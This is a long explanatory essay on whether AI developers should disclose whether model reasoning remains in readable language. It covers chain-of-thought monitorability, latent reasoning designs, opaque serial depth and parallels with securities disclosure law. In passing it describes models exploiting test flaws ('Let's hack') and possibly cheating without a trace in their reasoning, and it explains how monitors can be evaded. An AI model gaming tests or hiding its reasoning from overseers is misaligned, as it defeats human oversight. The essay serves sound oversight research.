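# Should AI developers be obliged to disclose whether model reasoning remains in natural language?

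## How AI models reason and what outsiders are shown

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce writing one small piece at a time. Since 2024, the leading AI companies have trained their models to work through hard problems in writing before answering. Researchers call this writing the chain of thought. Most of it is in ordinary language, so a person or another program can read it and sometimes catch a model planning to cheat on a test or obey a fraudster's instructions.

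Outsiders rarely get to read a model's reasoning, because the companies behind the best-known models show customers a summary or nothing. Newer designs also let a model do more of its reasoning in the numbers inside the network, which even the company's engineers cannot reliably read. The question of whether the law should require disclosure covers three facts: whether a model's reasoning stays in language, whether the people relying on the model see the reasoning or only a summary, and whether searches, code or other models affect an answer without those people seeing it. The right answer may differ for businesses that build on a model (deployers), regulators and ordinary users.

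The concern took its present form in July 2025 with *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. The researchers argued that readable reasoning gives overseers a rare view into AI systems, and that developers could easily lose it. They used "monitorability" to mean, roughly, how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

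### Why a model writes things down

To process a prompt, software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each list then passes through a series of layers, which adjust its numbers using the lists for earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces a single token. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process to produce the next one. Nearly all leading models use this design, which is called the transformer.

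The number of layers limits how many sequential steps a model can perform in one pass. The essay *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* gives the example of Qwen3-235B, one of the deepest open models of 2025, which has 94 layers with five sequential operations in each, or 470 per pass. Many problems need more steps than that. In an ordinary transformer, a result that emerges near the last layer can return to the first only if the model writes it out as a token, which the next pass takes as input. Korbak and colleagues therefore describe the chain of thought as a form of working memory, and Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to the working a person writes down while solving a hard maths problem.

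The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of a user who asks a model for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. The model tries 5 and 5, writes that the product is 25, then goes back and tries 3 and 7. Its final answer is much shorter than the text that led to it.

This mechanism does not require the written steps to make sense to a human reader, but they usually do because models first learn by imitating human writing and tend to keep using words in the same way afterwards. Korbak and colleagues argue that a transformer must use its chain of thought on a sufficiently difficult task, and that by default people can understand what it writes there. Models also often write out their reasoning when they do not need to. Researchers have found models writing phrases such as "Let's hack" while exploiting a flaw in a test.

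On a hard task, a model has to write out some of its reasoning, but an overseer may still see only harmless text, because the incriminating part may be short enough to fit inside the forward passes. Some dangerous actions may also need little reasoning. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how far the text reflects the computation that produced the answer, and "legibility" to mean how easily a person can follow it. A chain of thought can have either quality without the other.

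### How reasoning can leave the text

Latent reasoning, popularly called "neuralese", is reasoning that a model does in its internal calculations and never writes down. Developers can increase it in several ways, some of which have a much larger effect than others.

The mildest way to move reasoning out of text is to get more work out of each forward pass, by adding layers or training the model better. The model then does internally a step that an older model had to write out. This has gone on for years without any change of design. Raschka notes that OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) examines the longest chain of computation that open-weight models can run without passing through readable text. The length of that chain mostly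 tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly. The paper takes its underlying idea from *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026).

A looped transformer, also known as a recurrent-depth model, passes its internal numbers through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, so each token gets 44 layers' worth of computation while only 22 layers are held in memory. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for 192. Looping is attractive because it saves computation. In experiments Raschka describes, researchers estimated that it cut the amount needed to train a model to a given quality by roughly 7 to 18%. A looped model still produces tokens and can write a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between tokens. In September 2026 the news site The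 Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in GPT-6 Astra, which brought the technique to public attention.

The largest departure from natural-language reasoning is to feed a model's internal states forward without turning them into words. With a vocabulary of 100,000, each token conveys about 17 bits, roughly the size of one of the thousands of numbers in the model's internal state, so writing a token discards most of that state. A 2024 method called COCONUT avoids this loss by feeding the internal state into the next pass in place of a word. The full-bandwidth transformer, which researchers proposed in August 2026, keeps the words but gives each pass the latest token mixed with the final internal state from the pass before. An observer would still see text, but some of the reasoning would be carried by the internal state instead.

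Looping multiplies the hidden computation by a fixed number, whereas feeding states forward lets it grow for as long as the model keeps producing tokens. A 22-layer model that wrote 1,000 tokens could in principle chain 22,000 layers of computation without relying on the text. Sheffield and colleagues therefore single out the prospect of scaled-up full-bandwidth transformers as especially concerning.

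There is little evidence so far that such designs are useful. In the full-bandwidth experiment, a small model of a billion parameters wrote shorter reasoning on a set of mathematics problems with no loss of accuracy, but the shortening disappeared once the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. Training is also an obstacle. Ordinary transformers learn quickly because the hardware can process every token of a training passage at the same time, which is impossible if processing each token requires the finished result of the one before. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* weighs this obstacle and the commercial value of readable reasoning against the information lost when reasoning is put into text, and makes no confident forecast.

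A written chain of thought can also stop being useful without any change in the model's architecture. Korbak and colleagues warn that heavy training that rewards correct answers but not clarity may push it away from recognisable English. The reasoning would still pass through tokens, but fewer people could follow it. A deployer might then learn very little from a statement that the model "reasons in text", even though it would be true.

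### One request, and who sees each part of it

Suppose a travel company (the deployer) has built an assistant on Anthropic's model Claude, and a customer asks it about the weather in Paris. The weather question is the example in *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for programmers. The assistant is an agent, meaning that the model can use other programs, called tools, as it works. The company's software adds the company's instructions and a list of available tools to the question, then sends it all to Anthropic's servers. The customer normally sees only the question.

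The model writes its chain of thought on those servers, and the travel company never receives it in readable form. With the newer Claude models, the company receives a block whose text field is empty by default. If its programmers request it, the field contains a summary of the reasoning written by a different model. The block also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The company cannot read this copy, but its software has to send it back unchanged so that the model can continue from where it stopped. The company also pays for every token of the full reasoning. Anthropic offers no setting that returns the original text, and it warns programmers that several recent models may refuse a request to repeat their reasoning in the answer.

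The model then issues a tool call, a structured request to run a program named get_weather. The travel company's software runs the program and returns "20°C, sunny". The travel company can see both the call and the result because its own software handles them, while the customer sees only what the app displays. If Anthropic ran the tool on its own servers, or passed part of the job to another model, the travel company would know only what Anthropic reported. Finally, the model writes its answer, which everyone in the exchange can read.

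Other large developers have made similar choices. OpenAI tells programmers that it does not expose raw reasoning tokens and provides summaries only to those who opt in. It bills for the hidden text, which can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an interface that returns only the final output unless the programmer turns summaries on. The developers' reasons range from preventing misuse to stopping rivals from training on the text.

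| What there is to see | Developer | Deployer | User | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt with instructions | Yes | Yes | Own question only | Own test prompts |
| Raw chain of thought | Yes | No, only an encrypted copy | No | Only if the developer grants access |
| Reasoning summary | Yes | On request | If the deployer displays it | On request |
| Tools the deployer runs | Yes | Yes | If the deployer displays them | In its own tests |
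| Tools or models the developer runs | Yes | What the developer reports | What the deployer passes on | What the developer reports |
| Answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | In its own tests |

The developer's column matters most for safety because developers run the monitors that read raw reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring everything the model does in internal use, including its chains of thought. An outside evaluator who tests a model through the ordinary programming interface sees what a deployer sees, and needs the developer's permission to see more. A regulator takes no part in the exchange and sees only the documents that developers publish and whatever it can persuade or compel them to hand over.

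When someone uses a developer's own chatbot, the developer is also the deployer. But anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights on their own computers can read the whole chain of thought and check the design directly instead of relying on press reports.

### Where developers put facts about a model

Most outsiders therefore depend on what developers write. The fullest account is usually the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. System cards can change after publication. OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and amended it six days later, with a public change log that records new text on the limits of its alignment tests. The shorter safety overview published alongside it reports that Astra's monitorability was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

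Documentation for programmers is narrower and often more exact. A deployer who reads Anthropic's page learns that the visible reasoning is never the original, but the deployer's customers have little reason to read it. Marketing, which includes launch announcements, product pages and labels inside an app, reaches far more people but has the least room for qualifications. Regulatory filings are documents a company must submit by law, such as the prospectus it files before selling shares to the public. Officials and investors read them, and a false statement in one can carry legal penalties.

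Some facts appear in none of these. For example, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the reports about Astra in a social media post, saying the depth of its computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Deployers, users and officials may each have seen a different part of the record, or none of it.

### Three duties

If a developer replaces an ordinary transformer with a model that feeds its internal states forward, the law could treat the change in three quite different ways.

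A duty not to mislead would govern what the developer says. The developer would breach it by continuing to promise on its product page that customers can follow the model's reasoning step by step after that stopped being true, but might well comply by taking the page down and saying nothing.

Under a duty to disclose, a developer would be in breach if it said nothing when its models stopped reasoning in natural language. It would have to report the change in a set form and by a deadline, even if it had never made any claim about how its models reason.

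A duty to keep reasoning readable would forbid models with unreadable reasoning, or allow them only under conditions, no matter how open the developer was about them. The other duties don't restrict what developers build. A company could also keep its models' reasoning in clear English and still mislead customers about whether they were seeing the original reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish monitorability results in system cards once good tests exist. They suggested that developers might also record there any decision to go ahead with a design that lacks a monitorable chain of thought. They did not ask for a ban on such designs, and wrote that firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could get in the way of better safety methods. They also made no recommendation on whether to show users the raw text, because publicity might push developers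 to train the reasoning to look safe. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report how much computation their designs allow between pieces of readable text. Developers remain free to ignore both groups' requests.

Legal disclosure involves both a duty not to mislead and a duty to disclose. A rule requiring developers to keep reasoning readable would need a separate defence, because legislators would have to decide that readability is worth any resulting loss in performance. A disclosure rule would let deployers, regulators and users judge that for themselves, provided they learned the facts in time to act on them.

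## How securities law decides what must be disclosed

Securities law governs the sale of shares, bonds and similar investments. In the United States it rests mainly on the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the sale of new securities to the public, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which covers later trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) writes the detailed rules and enforces them, and investors who lose money can often sue.

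Companies know far more about their own business than investors do, and they have reasons to keep bad news quiet. Judges therefore ask separately whether a fact was important enough to matter, whether the company had a duty to mention it, whether the company's own words were misleading without it, and what an injured investor has to prove. Even if a judge found that the way a model reasons was important enough, an AI developer that said nothing about it might still escape liability on the other questions.

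### Which facts are material

A fact is material if it is important enough to matter legally. The leading definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and put five nominees on its ten-member board. The two companies then asked TSC's shareholders to approve a sale of all TSC's assets to National. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued over what the companies had left out of the document they sent to voters. They had not disclosed that National's president chaired TSC's board, or that the investment bank that had endorsed the deal had written a letter valuing part of the payment, warrants to buy National shares, at about $3.50 each when the market price was $5.25. At the lower value, the premium for holders of TSC's common stock fell from 22% to 2%.

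The appeals court had ruled for Northway because a reasonable shareholder "might" consider such facts important. The Supreme Court thought this test too easy to meet, because managers who feared being sued for leaving something out could protect themselves by burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion replaced "might" with "would": an omitted fact is material if it is substantially likely that a reasonable shareholder would think it important to the vote. The fact must have carried real weight with the shareholder, but it need not have changed the vote. In the phrase that courts quote most often, it would have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information" available.

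The total mix matters because people read each new fact alongside what they already know. TSC's shareholders already knew about the 34% stake and the five directors, so the justices declined to rule, without a trial, that the chairman's identity was material. They added that omitting the stake and the directors would have been indisputably misleading, even if it was uncertain whether National controlled TSC.

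Accountants have often treated an error of less than 5% in a figure such as net income as too small to matter. In Staff Accounting Bulletin 99, published in 1999, the SEC's staff warned companies not to rely on that threshold alone. A small error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a missed forecast or conceals an illegal payment. The bulletin is guidance and does not bind the courts, although judges have drawn on it. The same logic would apply to a model that kept 98% of its reasoning in text, if the other 2% included the steps an overseer most needed to see.

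These tests are easiest to apply to settled facts. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court had to deal with an event that might never happen. In 1976, executives of Combustion Engineering began merger talks with Basic. Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share, and investors who had sold after the first denial sued.

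Basic argued that merger talks become material only once the two sides have agreed on price and structure. The Court rejected this cut-off and adopted an earlier appeals court's approach of balancing the probability of an event against its magnitude for the company. Board resolutions, instructions to bankers and actual negotiations are evidence that a merger is likely. The merger's magnitude depends on factors such as the size of the two companies and the premium shareholders might receive.

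To see how the balance works, suppose a company's shares trade at $40 and a possible buyer is discussing $60, so a completed deal would add $20 a share. If the chance of a deal is 10%, the talks are worth about $2 a share, or 5% of the price. If the chance is 50%, they are worth $10, or 25%. Investors would surely want to know about the talks in the second case, and many would in the first, even though the deal is not more likely than not in either case. If the buyer instead wanted only a warehouse, and selling it would add 20 cents a share, even a 90% chance of a sale would be worth only 18 cents. Courts do not literally do this calculation, and the justices set no numerical threshold for materiality.

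Basic's supporters gave reasons for a clear cut-off, and the Court's replies are as relevant to AI as to mergers. One reason was that news of tentative talks would mislead investors. The Court, quoting another judge, said this assumes that investors are "nitwits". Another reason was that negotiations need secrecy. The Court replied that secrecy has nothing to do with how important a fact is, and that such arguments belong to the question of whether a company has a duty to disclose it. The same is true of AI developers' wish to stop rivals from training on their models' reasoning. That wish may be a good reason to excuse a developer from publishing something, but it doesn't make the hidden fact less important to a customer.

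The Court also refused to treat a fact as material merely because a company had falsely denied it. By that reasoning, a developer's false statement about a feature of its model would be immaterial if no reasonable customer would care about that feature.

A company may want to wait for firm scientific evidence before saying anything. Matrixx Initiatives sold Zicam, a cold remedy. Zicam's nasal products brought in 70% of the company's product revenue, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Decision in Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano Rejects Bright-Line Rule*. Investors alleged that three medical professionals and researchers had told Matrixx about more than ten patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, the New York Times reported. Matrixx meanwhile forecast growth of 50% and then 80%. It argued that the reports could not be material unless there were enough of them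 to be statistically significant, meaning too many to attribute to chance.

In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected statistical significance as the threshold for materiality. It held that the mere existence of complaints is not enough, but that the "something more" required can come from their source, content and context. In a law journal comment named after the case, Brecher objects that the ruling leaves companies unsure what is material. The objection is fair, since "something more" gives a company's lawyers little guidance. But a fixed threshold would have allowed Matrixx to stay quiet about a plausible threat to most of its revenue. AI developers are often in the same position, because the behaviours that worry them most are rare and their tests may catch only a few examples. A handful of credible cases in which a model cheated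 without leaving any trace in its chain of thought could be material long before anyone could calculate a reliable rate.

### Where a duty to speak comes from

A company can lawfully keep a material fact to itself. *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure* (Langevoort, 2025) traces this rule to an 1817 case about tobacco. A merchant named Organ learned that the War of 1812 was over, which was bound to raise the price of tobacco, and bought a large quantity from another merchant, Laidlaw, without mentioning the news. Chief Justice John Marshall held that Organ had no duty to volunteer it. But Laidlaw had asked whether there was any news, and Organ had said nothing. Marshall sent that part of the case back to the lower court to consider whether Organ had deceived Laidlaw.

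In *Basic*, the Court wrote that silence is not misleading "absent a duty to disclose", and that "no comment" is generally equivalent to silence. Mendelsohn and Brush write in *The Duties to Correct and Update* that investors might like companies to disclose material information at all times, but the law imposes no continuous duty to do so. Companies instead have narrower duties, most of which apply to particular documents.

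Before a company sells securities to the public, it must file a registration statement containing specified information about itself and the securities. After that, it files a long annual report on Form 10-K and three shorter quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. Certain events also require it to file a Form 8-K, usually within four business days.

In much of these forms, companies answer fixed questions, known as items, some of which call for judgement. Item 105 requires a company to describe the material factors that make investing in it risky. Item 303 requires managers to describe known trends or uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on sales or income. A company can answer every item properly and still keep other material facts secret. Langevoort gives the example of bribes paid to win business, which investors may well want to know about but the company may not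 have to disclose.

The disclosure rules also leave gaps between filings. Langevoort describes a company whose largest customers have sharply cut their orders because they are unhappy with its products. The managers hope to fix the problem before anyone notices, because they fear for their jobs and fear that the news would drive away other customers. Items 105 and 303 will probably require them to disclose the problem in the next filing, but that may be up to 90 days away. Before then, the chief executive is due to address an investor conference, and plans to talk only about the company's promising new products and careful cash management. The speech would be lawful only if it did not mislead the audience about the rest of the business.

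Other duties depend on what the company has already said, and to whom. Under the SEC's Regulation FD, a public company that gives material information to certain outsiders generally has to make it public. Courts disagree about whether a company must update a statement that was true when it was made but has since become outdated. This disagreement would matter more for AI developers than for most companies, because a developer can change a model several times a year while an old description of it stays online.

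### When a statement misleads

Companies have no general duty to speak, so they have some control over what they must disclose. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in *Matrixx* that they exercise it "by controlling what they say to the market" (quoted in the trade publication HBW Insight, 2011). A company that chooses to speak must tell the truth about material facts.

Lawyers call statements that are too vague to be proved true or false puffery, and treat them as harmless on the theory that no reasonable investor relies on them. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), Justice Elena Kagan imagined a chief executive who says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. That claim is more than puffery because anyone can check it against competitors' products. An AI developer could probably call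 a product "our most transparent model yet" without much legal risk, but a court could test a promise that customers can read every step of the model's reasoning.

*Omnicare* concerned an opinion that a supplier of medicines to nursing homes gave in a registration statement. The company said it believed its contracts with drug makers complied with the law. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks from those drug makers, and pension funds that had bought its shares argued that the statement was false. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, since someone who says "I think" or "we believe" admits the possibility of error. The speaker can still be liable for not holding the opinion, or for supporting it with a false fact.

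An honest opinion can also mislead through what it leaves out. Investors who read that a company believes its conduct is lawful will assume it has looked into the matter. If it never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers advised the opposite, the statement may be misleading. The company does not have to report every doubt. In the Court's example, it could leave out that one junior lawyer disagreed with six senior colleagues. Judges must read the opinion in context, including any hedges around it and the customs of the industry.

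Developers publish opinions about their models. Under *Omnicare*, a statement such as "we believe our monitors can follow the model's reasoning" would imply that somebody had made a serious attempt to find out. It would mislead if no one had run a test, or if the developer's own tests suggested otherwise. It would probably not mislead merely because one researcher on the team had doubts. Industry custom could help developers, though, because a reasonable reader might expect less investigation if companies routinely published such opinions on thin evidence and readers knew it.

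A half-truth is an accurate statement that misleads because of what it omits. Langevoort cites psychological research which found that people think half-truths less blameworthy than outright lies, and feel less guilty about telling them because their words were technically true. Securities law does not make this allowance for half-truths. Rule 10b-5(b), the SEC's main rule against fraud in securities trading, prohibits both false statements of material fact and the omission of material facts needed to keep the "statements made" from being misleading.

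The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) depended on the last phrase. A Macquarie subsidiary stored liquids, including a fuel oil that typically contains about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5% limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the oil had declined, and its shares fell about 41%. Moab Partners, an investor, argued that Item 303 had obliged Macquarie to disclose the threat and that failing to do so was enough to support a claim under Rule 10b-5(b).

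The justices unanimously disagreed. An investor who sues under Rule 10b-5(b) has to identify something the company said and show that the omission made it misleading. Justice Sotomayor compared a child who has eaten a whole cake and tells his parents that he had dessert with one who tells them nothing. The first child has told a half-truth, while the second has committed a pure omission, which the provision does not cover. Her other example of a half-truth was a seller of land who mentions two new roads planned nearby but not a third that might run through the property.

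Langevoort thinks that Macquarie was much closer to the case of the land seller than the Court allowed. Companies are supposed to list every known trend that meets the test in Item 303, so investors who see two trends listed will infer that there is no third, just as the land buyer who is told of two roads does. Langevoort therefore considers the incomplete list itself a half-truth. The Court rejected a broader argument, that any omission misleads investors because they know what Item 303 requires. It reasoned that every missing item would then become a half-truth and the words "statements made" would have no effect. But the justices declined to say what counts as a statement made, or how closely an omission must relate to it, and sent the case back.

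Their definition of a pure omission also leaves some room for argument, because it covers silence only "in circumstances that do not give any particular meaning to that silence". Suppose an AI developer stated in every system card for three years that its model was an ordinary transformer, then released a card without that sentence. Readers might reasonably infer from the omission that something had changed, and the developer would then have told them part of the truth. A claim that the card misled them would be stronger if they inferred that nothing had changed, though no court has had to decide such a case.

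### What an injured investor has to prove

A false or misleading statement does not by itself entitle an investor to compensation. In *Matrixx*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a private investor suing under Rule 10b-5 must prove a material misrepresentation or omission, made with scienter, in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. The investor must also prove that they relied on it and that it caused them an economic loss.

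Fraud requires a state of mind called scienter. The Congressional Research Service's *Duty to Disclose to Shareholders* (2011) quotes the classic definition, an intention "to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". Most US appeals courts also accept recklessness. Carelessness is not enough, so an employee who copied an outdated product description into a press release without checking it would probably not have committed fraud.

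Shareholders can establish reliance without proving that they read the false statement. Very few of them read corporate filings, and thousands could hardly each prove they had read the same false sentence. *Basic* therefore lets courts presume that people who trade in a well-developed market rely on the price, and that the price reflects what companies say in public. A company can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the professionals who set the price already knew the truth. Justice Byron White objected that judges were building law on economic theories they were poorly equipped to assess. The presumption survived, and it allows investors to sue as a group for very large sums.

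Section 11 of the 1933 Act is much tougher on companies but applies only to registration statements. Buyers can sue over a falsehood, a half-truth or a pure omission, meaning silence about a fact that the company was "required" to state. They do not have to prove intent to deceive or, usually, reliance. The company that issued the securities is liable even for an innocent mistake. Lawyers call this near-strict liability because the company can still escape it by showing that the buyer knew the truth, or reduce the damages by proving that something else caused the loss. Buyers can also sue directors and underwriters, who can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

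Suppose similar rules applied to AI, and a developer carelessly repeated last year's statement that its model reasons only in text, when this was no longer true. If the statement appeared on a product page, a rule like 10b-5 would make the developer liable only with evidence that it had been at least reckless. If it appeared in a mandatory filing before release, a rule like Section 11 would make the developer liable for the false statement without that evidence, and also for omitting a required description of the model's reasoning.

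The justices pointed out in *Macquarie* that the SEC can act against a company for breaking Item 303 even if no one has told a half-truth. Langevoort replies that this is less of a threat than it sounds, because two of the three tiers of civil penalty require a showing of fraud.

### Carrying the tests over to AI models

Most parts of this system have a recognisable counterpart in the documents that AI developers write, or might have to write.

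| Securities law | Counterpart for an AI model |
|---|---|
| Reasonable investor voting or trading | Reasonable deployer, official or user making a particular decision |
| Total mix of information | System card, programmers' documentation, marketing, staff posts and press reports |
| Probability and magnitude | Chance that important reasoning leaves the text, and the harm if it does |
| Opinion without a basis | "We believe our monitors can follow the model's reasoning", with no tests behind it |
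| Half-truth | "The model writes out its reasoning", with no mention that it also does much of it internally |
| Pure omission | Silence about how the model reasons |
| Registration statement | Document filed before a model's release |
| Periodic report | Scheduled update on models in use |
| Event-driven report | Prompt notice that a model's reasoning modality has changed |
| Scienter | What the developer's staff knew or recklessly ignored |
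| Reliance through the market price | None |

The Court wrote the materiality test for shareholder votes in *TSC* and later extended it to trading in *Basic*. In both settings, investors had to make a decision without a fact that someone else held. Deployers are in much the same position when they choose a model, sign a contract or decide how closely to check the model's work, because they usually cannot read the raw chain of thought and the developer can. *Omnicare* treats such special knowledge as a reason to read more into a speaker's opinions.

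The case for a half-truth rule may be stronger for AI than for securities. Langevoort argues that the speaker should bear the burden of telling the whole truth especially when listeners have no practical way to ask for more. Stock analysts can question executives on a conference call every quarter. A large deployer may be able to question a developer while negotiating a contract, but a small company that signs up online can only read the documentation.

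Materiality is harder to transfer, because it depends on what the reader is trying to decide. Investors have different tastes and plans, but nearly all of them care about what a share is worth, so a court can ask one question on behalf of them all. Deployers have no such shared concern. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that an insurer uses a model to settle claims and relies on the developer to monitor the chain of thought for signs of error or cheating. There is a 20% chance that the developer will switch to a less readable design during the contract, which the insurer expects would cost it an extra $3 million in bad claims. The insurer's expected loss is therefore $600,000, and it could buy a separate checking system for $150,000. An advertising agency that uses the same model to draft slogans, and has a person read each one, might expect to lose $5,000 if the developer switched, for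 an expected loss of $1,000. The insurer would plainly consider the switch important, but the agency might not.

In *Basic* the Court found no authority for varying the standard of materiality according to who was suing. An AI rule could also keep a single standard, but it would have to specify the decision that standard applies to. The test might be, for example, what a reasonable business would want to know before letting a model act without human review. Otherwise, developers could cite the agency as a reason to disclose nothing, or have the insurer in mind and disclose everything to everyone, producing the avalanche of information that the Court warned about in *TSC*.

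A regulator decides on the public's behalf whether to investigate or intervene, so even a small chance of serious harm to strangers can matter greatly to its decision. It may also have legal power to demand answers. A fixed list of questions would probably work better for regulators than asking developers to guess what a reasonable official would consider important. Many ordinary users, by contrast, would do nothing differently if they learned how a model's layers are arranged, though they might care a great deal whether the explanation on their screen was the model's own.

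The lack of a market price causes two further problems. Investors who never read a company's reports still get some protection from them, because professionals read the reports and trade on what they find. Chatbot users have no similar protection, because a subscription costs the same whether or not anybody has studied the system card. Users could also rarely prove that they had relied on a particular sentence in the card, so a rule modelled on 10b-5 would give them little unless legislators dropped or relaxed the reliance requirement.

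Share prices also provide evidence of what matters to investors. After Macquarie's shares fell by 41%, it was difficult to argue that investors did not care about the news. A developer's share price, if it has one, would be a poor guide to what matters to customers, because it reflects expected profit. A design that made a model cheaper to run but harder to oversee could raise the share price. Courts and regulators would instead have to examine whether customers who learned of a change switched models, added checks or asked for new contract terms. Researchers could also show similar groups of buyers the same documentation with and without the disputed fact and compare their choices. Such evidence would take longer to gather than a day's trading data and would be easier to dispute.

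Some of the people with the most at stake don't decide whether a model is used. A patient whose hospital uses a badly monitored model, for example, may never have heard of its developer. Securities law mostly compensates people who bought or sold securities, so a disclosure rule copied from it would help the patient only if the hospital or a regulator read the disclosure and acted on it.

Langevoort also warns that skilled lawyers learn which phrases courts have let pass and avoid the rest, until "compliance becomes wordplay". Phrases such as "reasons in text" would leave them plenty of room to do this. Financial reporting limits the problem to some extent, because companies prepare their accounts under generally accepted accounting principles and an independent auditor checks the annual figures. AI developers have no agreed standard for stating how much of a model's reasoning passes through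 readable text, so two companies with similar models could give honest but incompatible answers to the same question.

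## Measuring whether reasoning still passes through written language

A developer that describes its model as "reasoning in natural language" could mean any of five things: the model writes a chain of thought, it needs one to solve hard problems, a person can follow the text, the text accurately reflects the computation behind the answer, or reading the text helps an overseer catch misbehaviour.

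A model can fit some of these descriptions and not others. Suppose a model solves a tax question inside its forward passes, then writes a clear derivation that it never used. An accountant could follow every line and still learn nothing about how the model reached its answer. Another model's notes might look like gibberish to the accountant even though the model could not have solved the problem without them. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe monitoring as a chain of similar conditions, in which the later conditions no longer matter if an early one fails.

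Anyone with access to a model's raw output can check whether it writes a chain of thought, though it may do so on some tasks and not others. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra produced empty or nearly empty chains more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other questions need proper measurements.

### How much computation fits between words

Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computing steps a model can take without passing through readable text. "Serial" means that each step has to wait for the one before. Adding up 1,000 numbers takes 999 additions, but a large team could add pairs of numbers at the same time and finish in ten rounds, so the depth is ten.

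The simplest way to estimate depth is to count layers. In an ordinary 80-layer model, the longest route from one token to the next runs through 80 layers. Suppose the developer makes 20 of those layers run four times each, while the other 60 run once. The route is now 60 + (20 × 4) = 140 layers long, or 1.75 times the original. The model still stores 80 layers and writes a chain of thought one token at a time, so a person reading its output might not notice the change.

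The figure of 140 assumes that an early pass over one token cannot use the results of a late pass over the previous token. Some looped designs allow this to save memory. The hidden chain can then continue from token to token and grow with the length of the answer, even though no token gets more than four loops. A developer could easily leave out whether its design does this.

Layers are also a rough unit, because engineers can disagree about what counts as one. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, three Google DeepMind researchers instead break the computation into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count the operations in the longest chain. For Gemma 3, a family of open Google models, they calculated upper limits of 4,490 for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. They could not give exact depths because there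 is generally no practical way to find the shortest chain that would do the same job.

Sheffield and colleagues use a similar method but let each step do more work, so their figures are not comparable with Google DeepMind's. An earlier version of their paper, published by their employer Redwood Research, gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ h⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

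Here h is how many numbers represent each token, n is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the 80-layer model uses 8,192 numbers per token and handles texts of 131,072 tokens. The logarithms are 13 and 17, so each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, and the whole model has a depth of 6,880. The looped version has a depth of 12,040. Neither depth would stand out, since the deepest open models that reason in text have depths close to 17,000. But if the original model passed its internal state forward with every token, its depth would reach 6.88 million after 1,000 tokens.

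Any such count needs a rule for what is readable. Sheffield and colleagues propose one based on how the developer built the model rather than on what the model writes. Tokens count as language if the model first learned them by imitating material that people can understand, provided that the developer has not added new symbols or raw internal states to the output, or trained the model to use ordinary words as a code for something else. An engineer can apply this rule before training begins, using only the design and the training plan. But a chain of thought still counts as language if later training turns it into gibberish, so a model could have a low opaque serial depth even though nobody can read its reasoning.

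Researchers also disagree about how much depth is dangerous. In September 2026, the press reported that Astra used looping, which Fortune (2026) wrote had alarmed safety experts. OpenAI's chief scientist then compared Astra's depth to GPT-4's, but gave no number and no counting rule. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* collects several researchers' views. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, pointed out that the comparison would be true even if OpenAI could raise the number of loops whenever it liked. Fabien Roger had earlier suggested that a model relies mainly on text if it never performs more than 100,000 serial operations without it, a test that both versions of the 80-layer model would pass easily. Geoffrey Irving, who had consulted experts on circuit complexity, replied that only a very low limit on depth constrains a computation, and called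 a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound".

If Irving is right, limited depth alone does not make any leading model safe. A developer's figures could still show whether its next model can do more reasoning without writing it down than its last model could.

### What a model can do without writing

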